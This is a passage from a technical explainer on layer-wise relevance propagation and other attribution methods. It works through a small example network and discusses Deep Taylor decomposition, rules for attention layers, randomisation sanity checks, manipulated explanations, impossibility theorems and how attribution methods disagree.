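| Bounded-input, range 0 to 3 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 7 |

Every row uses the same network, image and score, but red's share varies from 2.4 to 8 depending on the rule, and green ranks above red under the last rule. An LRP importance score for red therefore means very little unless the rule is named.

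### The Deep Taylor justification

Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive the propagation rules from a common principle instead of choosing among them by their results.

A Taylor decomposition explains a score by comparing the image with a *root point*, a reference image at which the score is zero. Each input's relevance is its distance from the root point times the slope of the score there. According to *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), a good root point is the same picture with only the object removed, such as a photograph of a building with the building blurred out. Such images are hard to find automatically. Bach and colleagues warn that searching close to the original image can lead to one that looks identical to it, and that moving straight towards an image of another class can pass through images unlike any real photograph.

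Deep Taylor decomposition makes a separate expansion at each unit, where root points are easy to find. Samek and colleagues model a unit's relevance as its output times a constant. For filter A at pixel 2, the constant is 2, so its relevance is

2 × (red − green), as long as red is larger than green

The score is zero wherever red equals green. With (t, t) as the root point, red's relevance is 2 × (3 − t) and green's is −2 × (1 − t), which add up to 4 for every t. Most of the rules correspond to a particular t. LRP-ε stops short of a root, so it loses relevance.

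| Rule | Reference point (red, green) | Red's share of A's 4 | Green's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 6 | −2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (1, 0.33) | 4 | −1.33 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| z-plus | (1, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Bounded-input, range 0 to 3 | (1.8, 1.8) | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The actual pixel is (3, 1). Samek and colleagues attribute the noise in LRP-0 to its reference point, the origin, which is far from the data and so brings irrelevant factors into the comparison. The other reference points in the table are closer. They also argue that a reference point should stay within the range of its inputs, which favours positive reference points after a ReLU and the bounded-input rule at the pixels.

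I find this a useful way to understand the rules, but a weak reason to trust any one of them. The Taylor argument works equally well for every t, including t = 3, which would give green all of the relevance. Choosing the root nearest to (3, 1) does not settle which rule to trust either. That root is (2, 2), which divides the relevance equally and corresponds to another rule, the w²-rule, which uses squared weights and ignores the input values.

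The constant is also an approximation. It is exact for filter A because only a weighted sum lies between A and the score. Further down a deep network, the "constant" depends on the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that the approximation is still plausible because two nested sums dilute this dependence, but their argument doesn't bound the error. They also note that LRP-αβ has a Deep Taylor interpretation only when α = 1 and β = 0.

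Another limitation is that LRP makes a different comparison at each unit, and the reference points do not combine into one baseline image. With z-plus, filter A's reference at pixel 2 has a green value of 1, while filter B's reference at the same pixel has a green value of 0. The relevance scores therefore have no single point of comparison, unlike those of Integrated Gradients, which compares the image with one baseline that the user can name and inspect.

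### Different rules at different depths

In practice, people combine the rules. For a typical image classifier, Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only at the very top, LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and the topmost convolutional layers, and LRP-γ or LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers below. The bounded-input rule or the w²-rule then handles the pixels. They reason that it is hard to identify the positive or negative effect of each pixel in a deep stack of convolutions. Favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over groups of pixels that act together.

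Another rule, called "flat", ignores activations and weights and divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs. Starting it at an intermediate layer gives a deliberately coarse map. The rule gives every colour channel the same share, so it can't be used to compare colours.

The best combination of rules depends on the network. Samek and colleagues report that the positive-only rule is not selective enough on a typical image classifier, but worked better than a mixture of rules on a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric objects. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with the positive-only rule in every hidden layer and, if an objective measure of quality is available, searching over rules and constants. That seems sensible to me if the measure tests how well the map reflects the network. Searching for a map that merely looks right will favour a rule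 that makes the network seem better than it is.

### Biases, batch normalisation and skip connections

With LRP-0, a unit's inputs receive Rⱼ × (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) in total, and the rest goes to the bias. If the inputs contribute 3 and the bias 1, zⱼ is 4 and the inputs get three quarters of the unit's relevance. If the bias is −1, zⱼ is 2 and the inputs get one and a half times the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues therefore say that the bias absorbs or injects relevance.

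We can count the bias as one more input and include its share of the relevance in the total, divide that share equally among the real inputs, or leave the bias out of the calculation. Dividing it equally restores the total at the pixels but can give relevance to inputs that contributed nothing. In a network with large biases, I would rather report how much relevance the biases absorbed.

Batch normalisation standardises the values in a feature map during training. When the trained network classifies an image, it only multiplies each feature map by one constant and adds another. It can therefore be merged into a neighbouring convolutional or fully connected layer without changing any output, and Samek and colleagues do this before running LRP. Under LRP-0, merging doesn't change the relevance scores as long as the denominators include all the added constants. Under z-plus, it can change them,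 because a negative multiplier turns negative contributions into positive ones. Max-pooling passes all the relevance to the largest value, and average pooling is a weighted sum, so the ordinary rules apply to it.

A *skip connection* adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. LRP can treat this addition like any other sum. If the direct path supplies 3 and the block supplies 1, a relevance of 8 divides into 6 for the direct path and 2 for the block. If the block supplies −2 instead, the sum is only 1, and the same relevance divides into 24 and −16. Conservation holds in both cases, but the second needs LRP-ε because the two terms nearly cancel.

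Skip connections also complicate the calculation, because a unit may receive relevance from several later layers and must collect all of it before passing any back. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which automates this for general networks. It runs on the graph of operations that standard software already builds to compute gradients, and it normally waits at each operation until all the relevance from later operations has arrived.

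### What LRP guarantees

LRP's strongest formal property is conservation, which is exact when biases and ε are absent or included in the total. Conservation lets us read a relevance of 4 as 4 points of the score. LRP also needs no gradient, so it could pass relevance through the discontinuous ranking step in Bach and colleagues' shape classifier.

However, LRP can give zero relevance to an input that changed the output. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous section, the hidden unit is off at x = 2, and the output of 1 comes entirely from a bias. All the rules above therefore give x zero relevance, as gradient × input does. Counting the bias as an input preserves conservation here but doesn't make the attribution more informative.

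LRP also lacks *implementation invariance*, the requirement that two networks computing the same function should get the same attributions. Suppose that, in the example network, two intermediate units compute green and 2 × green, and filter A computes red + green − 2 × green instead of red − green. The network still gives the same score for every image with non-negative values. At pixel 2, however, A's positive contributions are now 3 from red and 1 from green, so z-plus assigns 3 of A's relevance to red and 1 to green. With filter B's relevance added, the totals change from 4 for red and 3 for green to 3 for red and 4 for green, which reverses the ranking of the colours.

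LRP-0 gives the same answer for both versions, because here it equals gradient × input. The rules that reduce its noise do so by using details of how the network computes its function. This may suit an engineer who wants to know what happens inside one particular network, but probably not someone asking how much red matters to the function.

### Attention layers

Transformers contain operations that are not weighted sums with fixed weights. A transformer divides an image into patches, or a text into short pieces called *tokens*, and represents each one by a list of numbers. An attention layer then computes

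output = A × V

where V holds values computed from the tokens, and A holds weights that determine how much each token draws on every other. The network computes the weights from the same tokens, by comparing two further lists, queries and keys, and passing the results through softmax. Both factors therefore depend on the input, and it isn't obvious how to divide relevance between them.

The same problem arose earlier in LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, which multiply a signal by a "gate" between 0 and 1. Samek and colleagues describe three rules for this product: give all the relevance to the signal, split it in proportion to the sizes of the two numbers, or give half to each. They report that the first rule worked clearly best on standard LSTMs. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers of each token, as the main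 reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its method, now known as CP-LRP, treats attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values.

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) objected that this does not explain how the attention weights are computed. Their method has a rule for each operation.

- In a product of two computed numbers, each factor gets half the relevance. An attention weight of 0.5 times a value of 6 contributes 3 to the output, and if those 3 carry a relevance of 3, each factor gets 1.5.
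- Softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ follows Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′), where the primes mark relevance arriving from above. Softmax gives equal positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues treat part of its output as a hidden bias and let that bias absorb relevance.
- Layer normalisation passes relevance through unchanged, because a direct linear approximation would let a bias term absorb nearly all of it.
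- Activation functions with one input and one output also pass relevance through unchanged.

AttnLRP's developers tested it by replacing inputs with a baseline, first from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order. They measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output, where a larger area is better. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, AttnLRP scored 6.19, Integrated Gradients 1.54 and gradient × input 0.80. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with LRP-ε throughout, but 6.06 with LRP-γ in its linear layers. So in that model, almost all of AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP came from the γ rule, and very little from its new treatment of attention. In the language model LLaMa 2-7b, predicting words from Wikipedia, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85, so the attention rules made more of a difference there.

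You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found that splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors breaks implementation invariance. For example, in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the numbers get relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. They also built two versions of a small attention network without softmax that computed the same function but multiplied in a different order. AttnLRP's attributions for the two versions correlated at only 0.79.

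They then compared the scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP with the effect of removing one token at a time. With the language model BERT on short film-review sentences, CP-LRP's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the removal effects, and AttnLRP's had a correlation of 0.22. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. This suggests that propagating relevance through softmax can make the scores worse, especially in the middle and later layers, where You and colleagues found that skipping it helped most.

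It does not settle which method is better. Removing one token at a time misses interactions, which is also why removing one colour at a time accounted for only 3 of the example network's 7 points. In a test by You and colleagues that removed many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on the short sentences and CP-LRP on the long reviews. Achtibat and colleagues had found AttnLRP ahead on the same collection of long reviews, but they used LLaMa 2-7b. The ranking seems to depend on the model, the text and the test.

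### LRP on language and multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

LRP is attractive for large models partly because AttnLRP takes about as long as a single backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements LRP-ε for a forecasting transformer as the input times a modified gradient, which standard gradient software can compute. It then averages the absolute relevance over many samples to get one global score per input.

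The other advantage is that the backward pass gives every intermediate unit a relevance. Achtibat and colleagues used this on the language model Phi-1.5, which completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". They used the relevances to find a unit that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another unit, related to sweets, the model continued a similar sentence about ice bears with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The experiment shows that these units affect the output, but because both were changed at once, it is weaker evidence of how much the first one mattered. *CRANE* (2026) similarly looks for units specific to one language in multilingual models by adding up each unit's relevance over the tokens of a text. The relevance that passes through one chosen unit, called conditional relevance, is also useful for scoring convolutional filters.

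*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies why language models fail on realistic tasks. It starts the backward pass from the difference between two output scores to examine why the model scored one token above another. It uses AttnLRP for its accuracy but acknowledges that the method relaxes strict conservation. *CRANE* presents conservation as a basic principle of its attributions, but it adopts the transformer rules of Achtibat and colleagues, in which softmax absorbs relevance. Relevance in a transformer study can be read as an exact share of the output only if the total is conserved, which is worth checking.

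Some relevance is lost because the rules leave out parts of the model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers did not propagate relevance through the fully connected blocks between the attention layers. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions ignore the positional encoding, the numbers that represent the position of each token or patch. The relevance that belongs to position is then lost, so the total is not conserved.

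*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses relevance to change a model's behaviour while it runs. The paper studies models that answer questions about images or sound and sometimes describe things that are not there. AttnLRP gave most of the relevance to the text tokens, and this imbalance tended to be strongest when the model was wrong. Before the model generates each output token, the method adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers to move relevance towards the image or sound. A penalty keeps the predictions close to the original ones.

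For LLaVA-1.5-7B, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The share of captions mentioning at least one absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, although the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present. These improvements are good evidence that the total relevance assigned to the image is related to how much the model uses it. They are weaker evidence for the relevance of any single patch, because the method shifts relevance towards all the image tokens at once.

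## Where saliency maps and LRP mislead

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a photograph, so researchers usually look for failures indirectly. They change something that should alter the map, such as the network's weights, or something that should not, such as the scale of the pixel values, and check whether the map changes.

### Maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its maps changed. In one test they replaced the weights with random numbers, either layer by layer from the one that computes the class scores downwards, or in a single layer at a time. In the other they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. A map that stays the same in these tests can't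 help explain what the network learned.

When the weights were randomised, the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but those from guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM barely changed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the original code had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when early layers were randomised. However, their own guided backpropagation maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

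With Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, a bird in a photograph was still visible in the maps after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomised. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the image, so its shapes remain visible whatever the gradient is.

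The example network shows the same effect. If we replace the last layer's weights of 2 and 1 with −1 and 3, the score is still 7. Gradient × input changes from (0, 2) and (6, −1) to (0, 6) and (−3, 4), so both signs at pixel 2 flip. The saliency map changes from (1, 2) to (3, 4), but pixel 2 still ranks first.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained network. They explain this using a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform region but changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces outlines. A viewer who expects to see the object will find it in such a map.

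*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of networks that recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves, ran the weight test on 40 images of apple leaves. These are the correlations between the original maps and those after randomisation:

| Randomised layers | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| The four blocks before those as well | 0.32 | 0.29 |
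| Whole network | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The classifier is the layer that turns features into scores for the 38 classes. SmoothGrad's maps changed little without it, so *FedXCrop* concludes that the method partly fails the check. However, the study averaged absolute gradients, so its SmoothGrad maps could not show a change of sign. The sample was also small, with forty images from one kind of plant.

### The objection to randomisation tests

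In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include several of LRP's inventors, noticed that two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient methods when the weights were randomised, but much better when the group blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured how far the network's output fell.

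Researchers usually compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which includes the covariance between the two maps. Random noise has no covariance with anything, so a method that returned pure noise would get a near-perfect result in the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and this defect may explain part of their success.

They also argue that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In the example network, filter A is off at pixel 1, and red's gradient there is zero whatever the last layer's weights are. Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has them, the new class scores correlated strongly with the old ones. LRP's map barely changed, because most of the relevance travelled through the skip connection.

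Strong activations also tend to stay important when the weights are random. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. If the strong group's total contribution to a unit in the layer above is positive, their formula gives the weak group only about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it.

Binder and colleagues still accept randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether a map depends on the weights, but reject it as a way of ranking the methods that pass. That seems right to me. Guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the last layer is a real failure, because that layer decides the class. The gap between 0.75 and 0.39 in the crop study is a reason to be careful with SmoothGrad, but it doesn't prove that Grad-CAM is more faithful.

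The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network.

### How positive-only rules lose information

Sixt and colleagues found a mathematical reason why some LRP maps hardly depend on the later layers. Under the z-plus rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in non-negative shares that add up to 1. The shares for a whole layer form a matrix with one column per unit, and running LRP through several layers multiplies these matrices together.

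Suppose that a layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and the second passes on 40% and 60%. If every layer has the same shares, it soon makes little difference where the relevance started:

| Layers passed | All relevance starts at unit 1 | All relevance starts at unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
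| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

The two starting points could stand for "cat" and "dog". Each layer mixes the relevance further and shrinks the gap between them to 30% of its previous size. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of *rank 1*, whose columns all point in the same direction. Once the product has converged, the layers above can change the map's overall scale or sign but not its pattern.

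The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The example network does not meet these conditions, because at pixel 2 filter A passes everything to red and filter B passes everything to green, so nothing mixes. With any 1×1 filters, mixing happens only within each position. Wider filters overlap and so spread the convergence across the image, though more slowly than fully connected layers do.

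A real network has a limited number of layers, so the theorem alone doesn't show how closely the directions converge. Sixt and colleagues measured this by replacing the relevance at a late layer with two different random vectors, propagating both down, and comparing their directions using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. On VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and ResNet-50, every modified backward rule except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99 in some setting. Even in a six-layer network, the median for z-plus was above 0.999999.

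The LRP rules behaved as follows:

| Rule | Does it converge? |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | No, it equals gradient × input |
| z-plus | Yes, and among the fastest |
| Bounded-input and w² | Yes, since their shares are never negative |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, in the experiments |
| LRP-αβ, α = 5, β = 4 | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| LRP-0 in the last dense layers, LRP-αβ below | Partly on VGG-16, yes on ResNet-50 |

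Negative shares can stop different starting points from converging, but they also bring back noise, as happened with large values of α and β. The mixed rule in the last row is similar to the combinations that Samek and colleagues recommend. On VGG-16, it let the top layers strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map, but not change the details within them. LRP-γ was not tested, but it approaches z-plus as γ grows, so a large γ should also cause convergence.

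DeepLIFT does not converge because positive and negative relevance can influence each other as they are propagated back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) offers another explanation for LRP's weak response to randomisation. It proves limits on the size of LRP-αβ relevances that do not depend on the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding limit for gradients does. But these limits do not determine which pixels receive the relevance, so the matrix argument explains the unchanged patterns better.

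How much this matters depends on the use. Sixt and colleagues suggest that it may be harmless for finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and little in the image points to another class. Most ImageNet photographs also show one kind of object, so a map of generally conspicuous activity will often cover the pixels that matter. This may be why LRP does well in tests where researchers blur patches of the image. Doing well in those tests is therefore only weak evidence that the map explains why the network chose one class over another.

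Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, try to make positive-only propagation more useful by splitting a ReLU network into two networks with non-negative weights, whose difference is the original output. Each ReLU splits by the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

On VGG-16, the highest point of the SplitLRP map fell on the object in 87% of cases, compared with 68% for LRP-γ applied at the pixels. SplitLRP did worse on a measure of how quickly the score falls as important regions are removed. Neither measure compares the maps of different classes.

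### Similar maps for different classes

In an example from Sixt and colleagues, VGG-16's z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical on a photograph of a cat and a dog. Convergence explains this, but maps can also look alike because two classes share evidence.

Suppose the example network has a second class whose last-layer weights are 1 for both filters, which gives it a score of 5. With z-plus, the first class gives 4 to red and 3 to green, and the second gives 2 to red and 3 to green. Green therefore looks important for both classes, although filter B adds 3 to each score and does nothing to separate them. The difference of 2 between the scores comes entirely from filter A.

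*Contrastive LRP* addresses this by subtracting relevance for the other classes. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) describes a backward pass that starts with the score S at the chosen class and −S/(N − 1) at each of the other N − 1 classes. The final map keeps only positive values. In the example, the starting values are 7 and −7. Red gets 4 − 2.8 = 1.2 and green gets 3 − 4.2 = −1.2, so only red at pixel 2 remains.

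Iwana and colleagues object that this penalises every other class equally, even those with no support in the image. A bird can lose relevance because ImageNet has about 60 bird classes that share its features. Their own method starts from the gradient of the softmax probability. If p is the probability of the chosen class and q that of another class, the starting values are

p(1 − p) for the chosen class and −pq for each other class

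A competing class with a high probability loses more relevance than one with a probability near zero. With two classes, the two methods produce maps that differ only in scale.

On photographs containing several objects, Iwana and colleagues found that both methods separated a zebra from other animals better than ordinary LRP did. Both did poorly when the target was a minor part of the picture, such as chocolate sauce, because the other classes overwhelmed it. Iwana and colleagues' own method also did poorly when the object filled the image.

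Subtracting one class's map from another's does not fix the convergence problem. The two maps are nearly identical, so the difference is small, and Sixt and colleagues found that most of the information from higher layers was still lost in the lower ones. A contrastive map is useful for explaining why a network chose one class over another, but it needs a backward rule that carries class-specific information down to the pixels.

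### Equivalent networks with different maps

LRP can produce different relevance scores for two networks that compute the same function, as the rewritten filter in the previous section showed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found a similar problem that also affects gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. They added a constant to every input and changed the first layer's biases to cancel it, so the new network gives the same output for each shifted image as the old one gave for the original.

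In the example network, we can add 1 to every red value and give filter A a bias of −1. The pixels become (2, 2) and (4, 1), and filter A still computes −1 and 2 before the ReLU. The score stays 7, but gradient × input for red rises from 6 to 8. The attributions now add up to 9 because they leave out the bias's contribution of −2.

| Attribution for red | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, or LRP-0 | 6 | 8 |
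| Integrated Gradients from zero | 6 | 5.33 |
| Integrated Gradients from black | 6 | 6 |
| z-plus | 4 | 4 |
| Bounded-input, original range 0 to 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

After the shift, black has a red value of 1, so "zero" and "black" are different baselines. The bounded-input rule gives the same result as long as its limits move with the data, to 1 and 4 for red. The z-plus result is unchanged only because red is filter A's one positive input. The plain gradient is the same in both networks.

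Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks on handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Zero means black for the first network and white for the second, so gradient × input cannot assign any relevance to the white strokes of a digit in the second. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and LRP with a zero reference point all produced different maps for the two networks, but Integrated Gradients with a black baseline did not.

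They then chose a shift that varied from pixel to pixel so that a drawing of a cat appeared in the attributions for a digit, even with a black baseline. PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

These results are less troubling if we treat the baseline as an image rather than a fixed number. Shifting the baseline along with the data restores the original Integrated Gradients exactly. A baseline of zero gives different maps because zero represents a different picture in each network, and each map is correct for the picture it uses as a baseline. But many pipelines subtract a mean from each channel before classification, and a user who then applies gradient × input is comparing the image with the average colour, perhaps without knowing it.

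### Invisible edits to the image

A small change to an image can alter its map even when the network's weights and output stay the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone with access to the network can choose the new map. They searched for an edited image x′ that minimised

‖h(x′) − target map‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

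Here h is the attribution method, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. This γ is unrelated to the γ in LRP.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" reports tests of six explanation methods on VGG-16, using 100 images for each. The methods included the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and LRP with the z-plus and bounded-input rules. Hardly visible changes to a photograph of a dog gave it the map of a cat. In another case, the map spelled out a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated. The classification never changed, and the results were similar on three other networks.

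All the images with a given score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it greatly changes the gradient's direction, and therefore the saliency map, while the score stays the same. In a ReLU network, the surface is made of flat pieces and bends only at the kinks where they meet.

We can see such a kink in the example network by raising red at pixel 1 to 1.99. The score is then 7 and the gradient at that pixel is (0, 1). Lowering green from 2 to 1.98 switches filter A on, which adds 0.02 to the score and offsets the 0.02 lost from filter B. The score is still 7, but the gradient is now (2, −1).

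For networks with a smoother function in place of ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the normalised gradient is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. Their replacement is *softplus*:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz))

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and a smaller value of its parameter β gives a gentler bend and a lower limit on how much the map can change. "Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" therefore proposes computing the map on a softplus copy of the network and leaving the classifier unchanged. In the paper's tests, a β of about 1 worked well, and lowering β recovered the original maps from manipulated images for both LRP and gradients. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed many backward passes instead of one.

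With a β of 1, the edit above changes red's slope at pixel 1 only from 0.995 to 1.005, instead of from 0 to 2. However, the map now describes a slightly different network. In the original image, filter A is clearly off at pixel 1, but red still has a slope of 0.54 there in the smoothed copy. Smoothing also makes an attack harder, but an attacker can still target the smoothed map directly.

These experiments show that an unsmoothed map can't serve as proof of a network's reasoning when the person who supplied the image has an interest in the answer. They don't show that maps of ordinary photographs are arbitrary, because the edits are deliberate.

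### The impossibility theorems

The failures so far belong to particular methods, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for all methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions that each use one input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

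Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

The theorem concerns inferences about how the model behaves near an example. A user might conclude from a positive attribution that raising the input would raise the score, or from a zero attribution that changing the input would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions:

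- The input can vary over some interval around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include any of the local behaviours in question, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the attribution can beat random guessing in the worst case. The true positive and true negative rates that such a test can guarantee add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

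A model with a single input shows why. Take an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, and compare three functions:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in all three cases, but raising the input increases the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs. The theorem also applies to groups of inputs, such as all the red values in an image.

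The plain gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether a sufficiently small change has an effect, but this guarantee does not extend to larger changes.

LRP is not one of the methods named in the paper, and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, because LRP conserves the score itself rather than a difference from a chosen baseline. The same inferences can still fail with LRP. In the example network, the z-plus rule gives green at pixel 2 a relevance of +1, although raising green there lowers the score.

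The theorem assumes that networks can combine any local behaviour with any behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks without biases cannot do this, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In these networks, if the inputs are positive, Integrated Gradients from black equals gradient × input. Each attribution then has the same sign as the slope, so its sign shows whether a small increase in the input raises or lowers the output.

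The theorem covers the worst case, but training produces only some of the possible networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether attributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the example, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was near chance.

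The image result is limited because each test concerned a single pixel, which usually has little effect on a classifier. It doesn't show how well the maps would predict the effect of changing an object or a whole colour. The theorem shows that an attribution doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of what would happen if the image changed, but the attribution can still account for where the difference from a baseline came from.

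To predict how a model's output will respond to changed inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on such inputs, which can take many runs. In their example of a watermark covering ten pixels, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This guarantee requires a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Testing one specific change, such as setting red to zero, takes only one extra run.

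*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that the attributions add up to the score. The proof uses the fact that equally good models can rely on correlated features to different degrees. If one trained network relies more on red and another more on green, a stable ranking must be the same for both, so it either misdescribes one of them or leaves the two colours tied.

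## How attribution methods disagree and how they are tested

A gradient map and an LRP map of the same photograph can look very different even when both are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity and LRP estimates contribution. They can also differ because one of them misrepresents the network. Researchers cannot tell which is the case by looking at the maps, so they measure how much the methods disagree and then test each method against something else, such as the effect of removing pixels.

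### Disagreement between different questions

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter. The gradient was large on the empty street, because adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score. LRP highlighted the scooter itself. Both maps are reasonable, since they measure different things.

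This doesn't justify every disagreement. LRP-0, z-plus and the bounded-input rule give red different shares of the example network's score because they use different reference points, so in a sense they also answer different questions. But someone who only asks how much red contributed hasn't chosen a reference point, and probably doesn't know there was a choice.

### Measuring disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought that the numbers themselves were not comparable between methods.

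The group turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs when ranking:

- *Feature agreement* is the fraction of the k features that both methods have in their top k.
- *Rank agreement* counts only shared features that have the same rank in both lists.
- *Sign agreement* counts only shared features that have the same sign.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same rank and the same sign.

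For two attributions E₁ and E₂, the first measure is

Feature agreement = |top(E₁, k) ∩ top(E₂, k)| / k

and the other three also divide by k. The remaining two measures compare the order of a set of features that the user chooses. One is Spearman's rank correlation, and the other is the fraction of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Here are five of the measures for the four input values of the example network, with k = 3 and the rank correlation taken over all four values:

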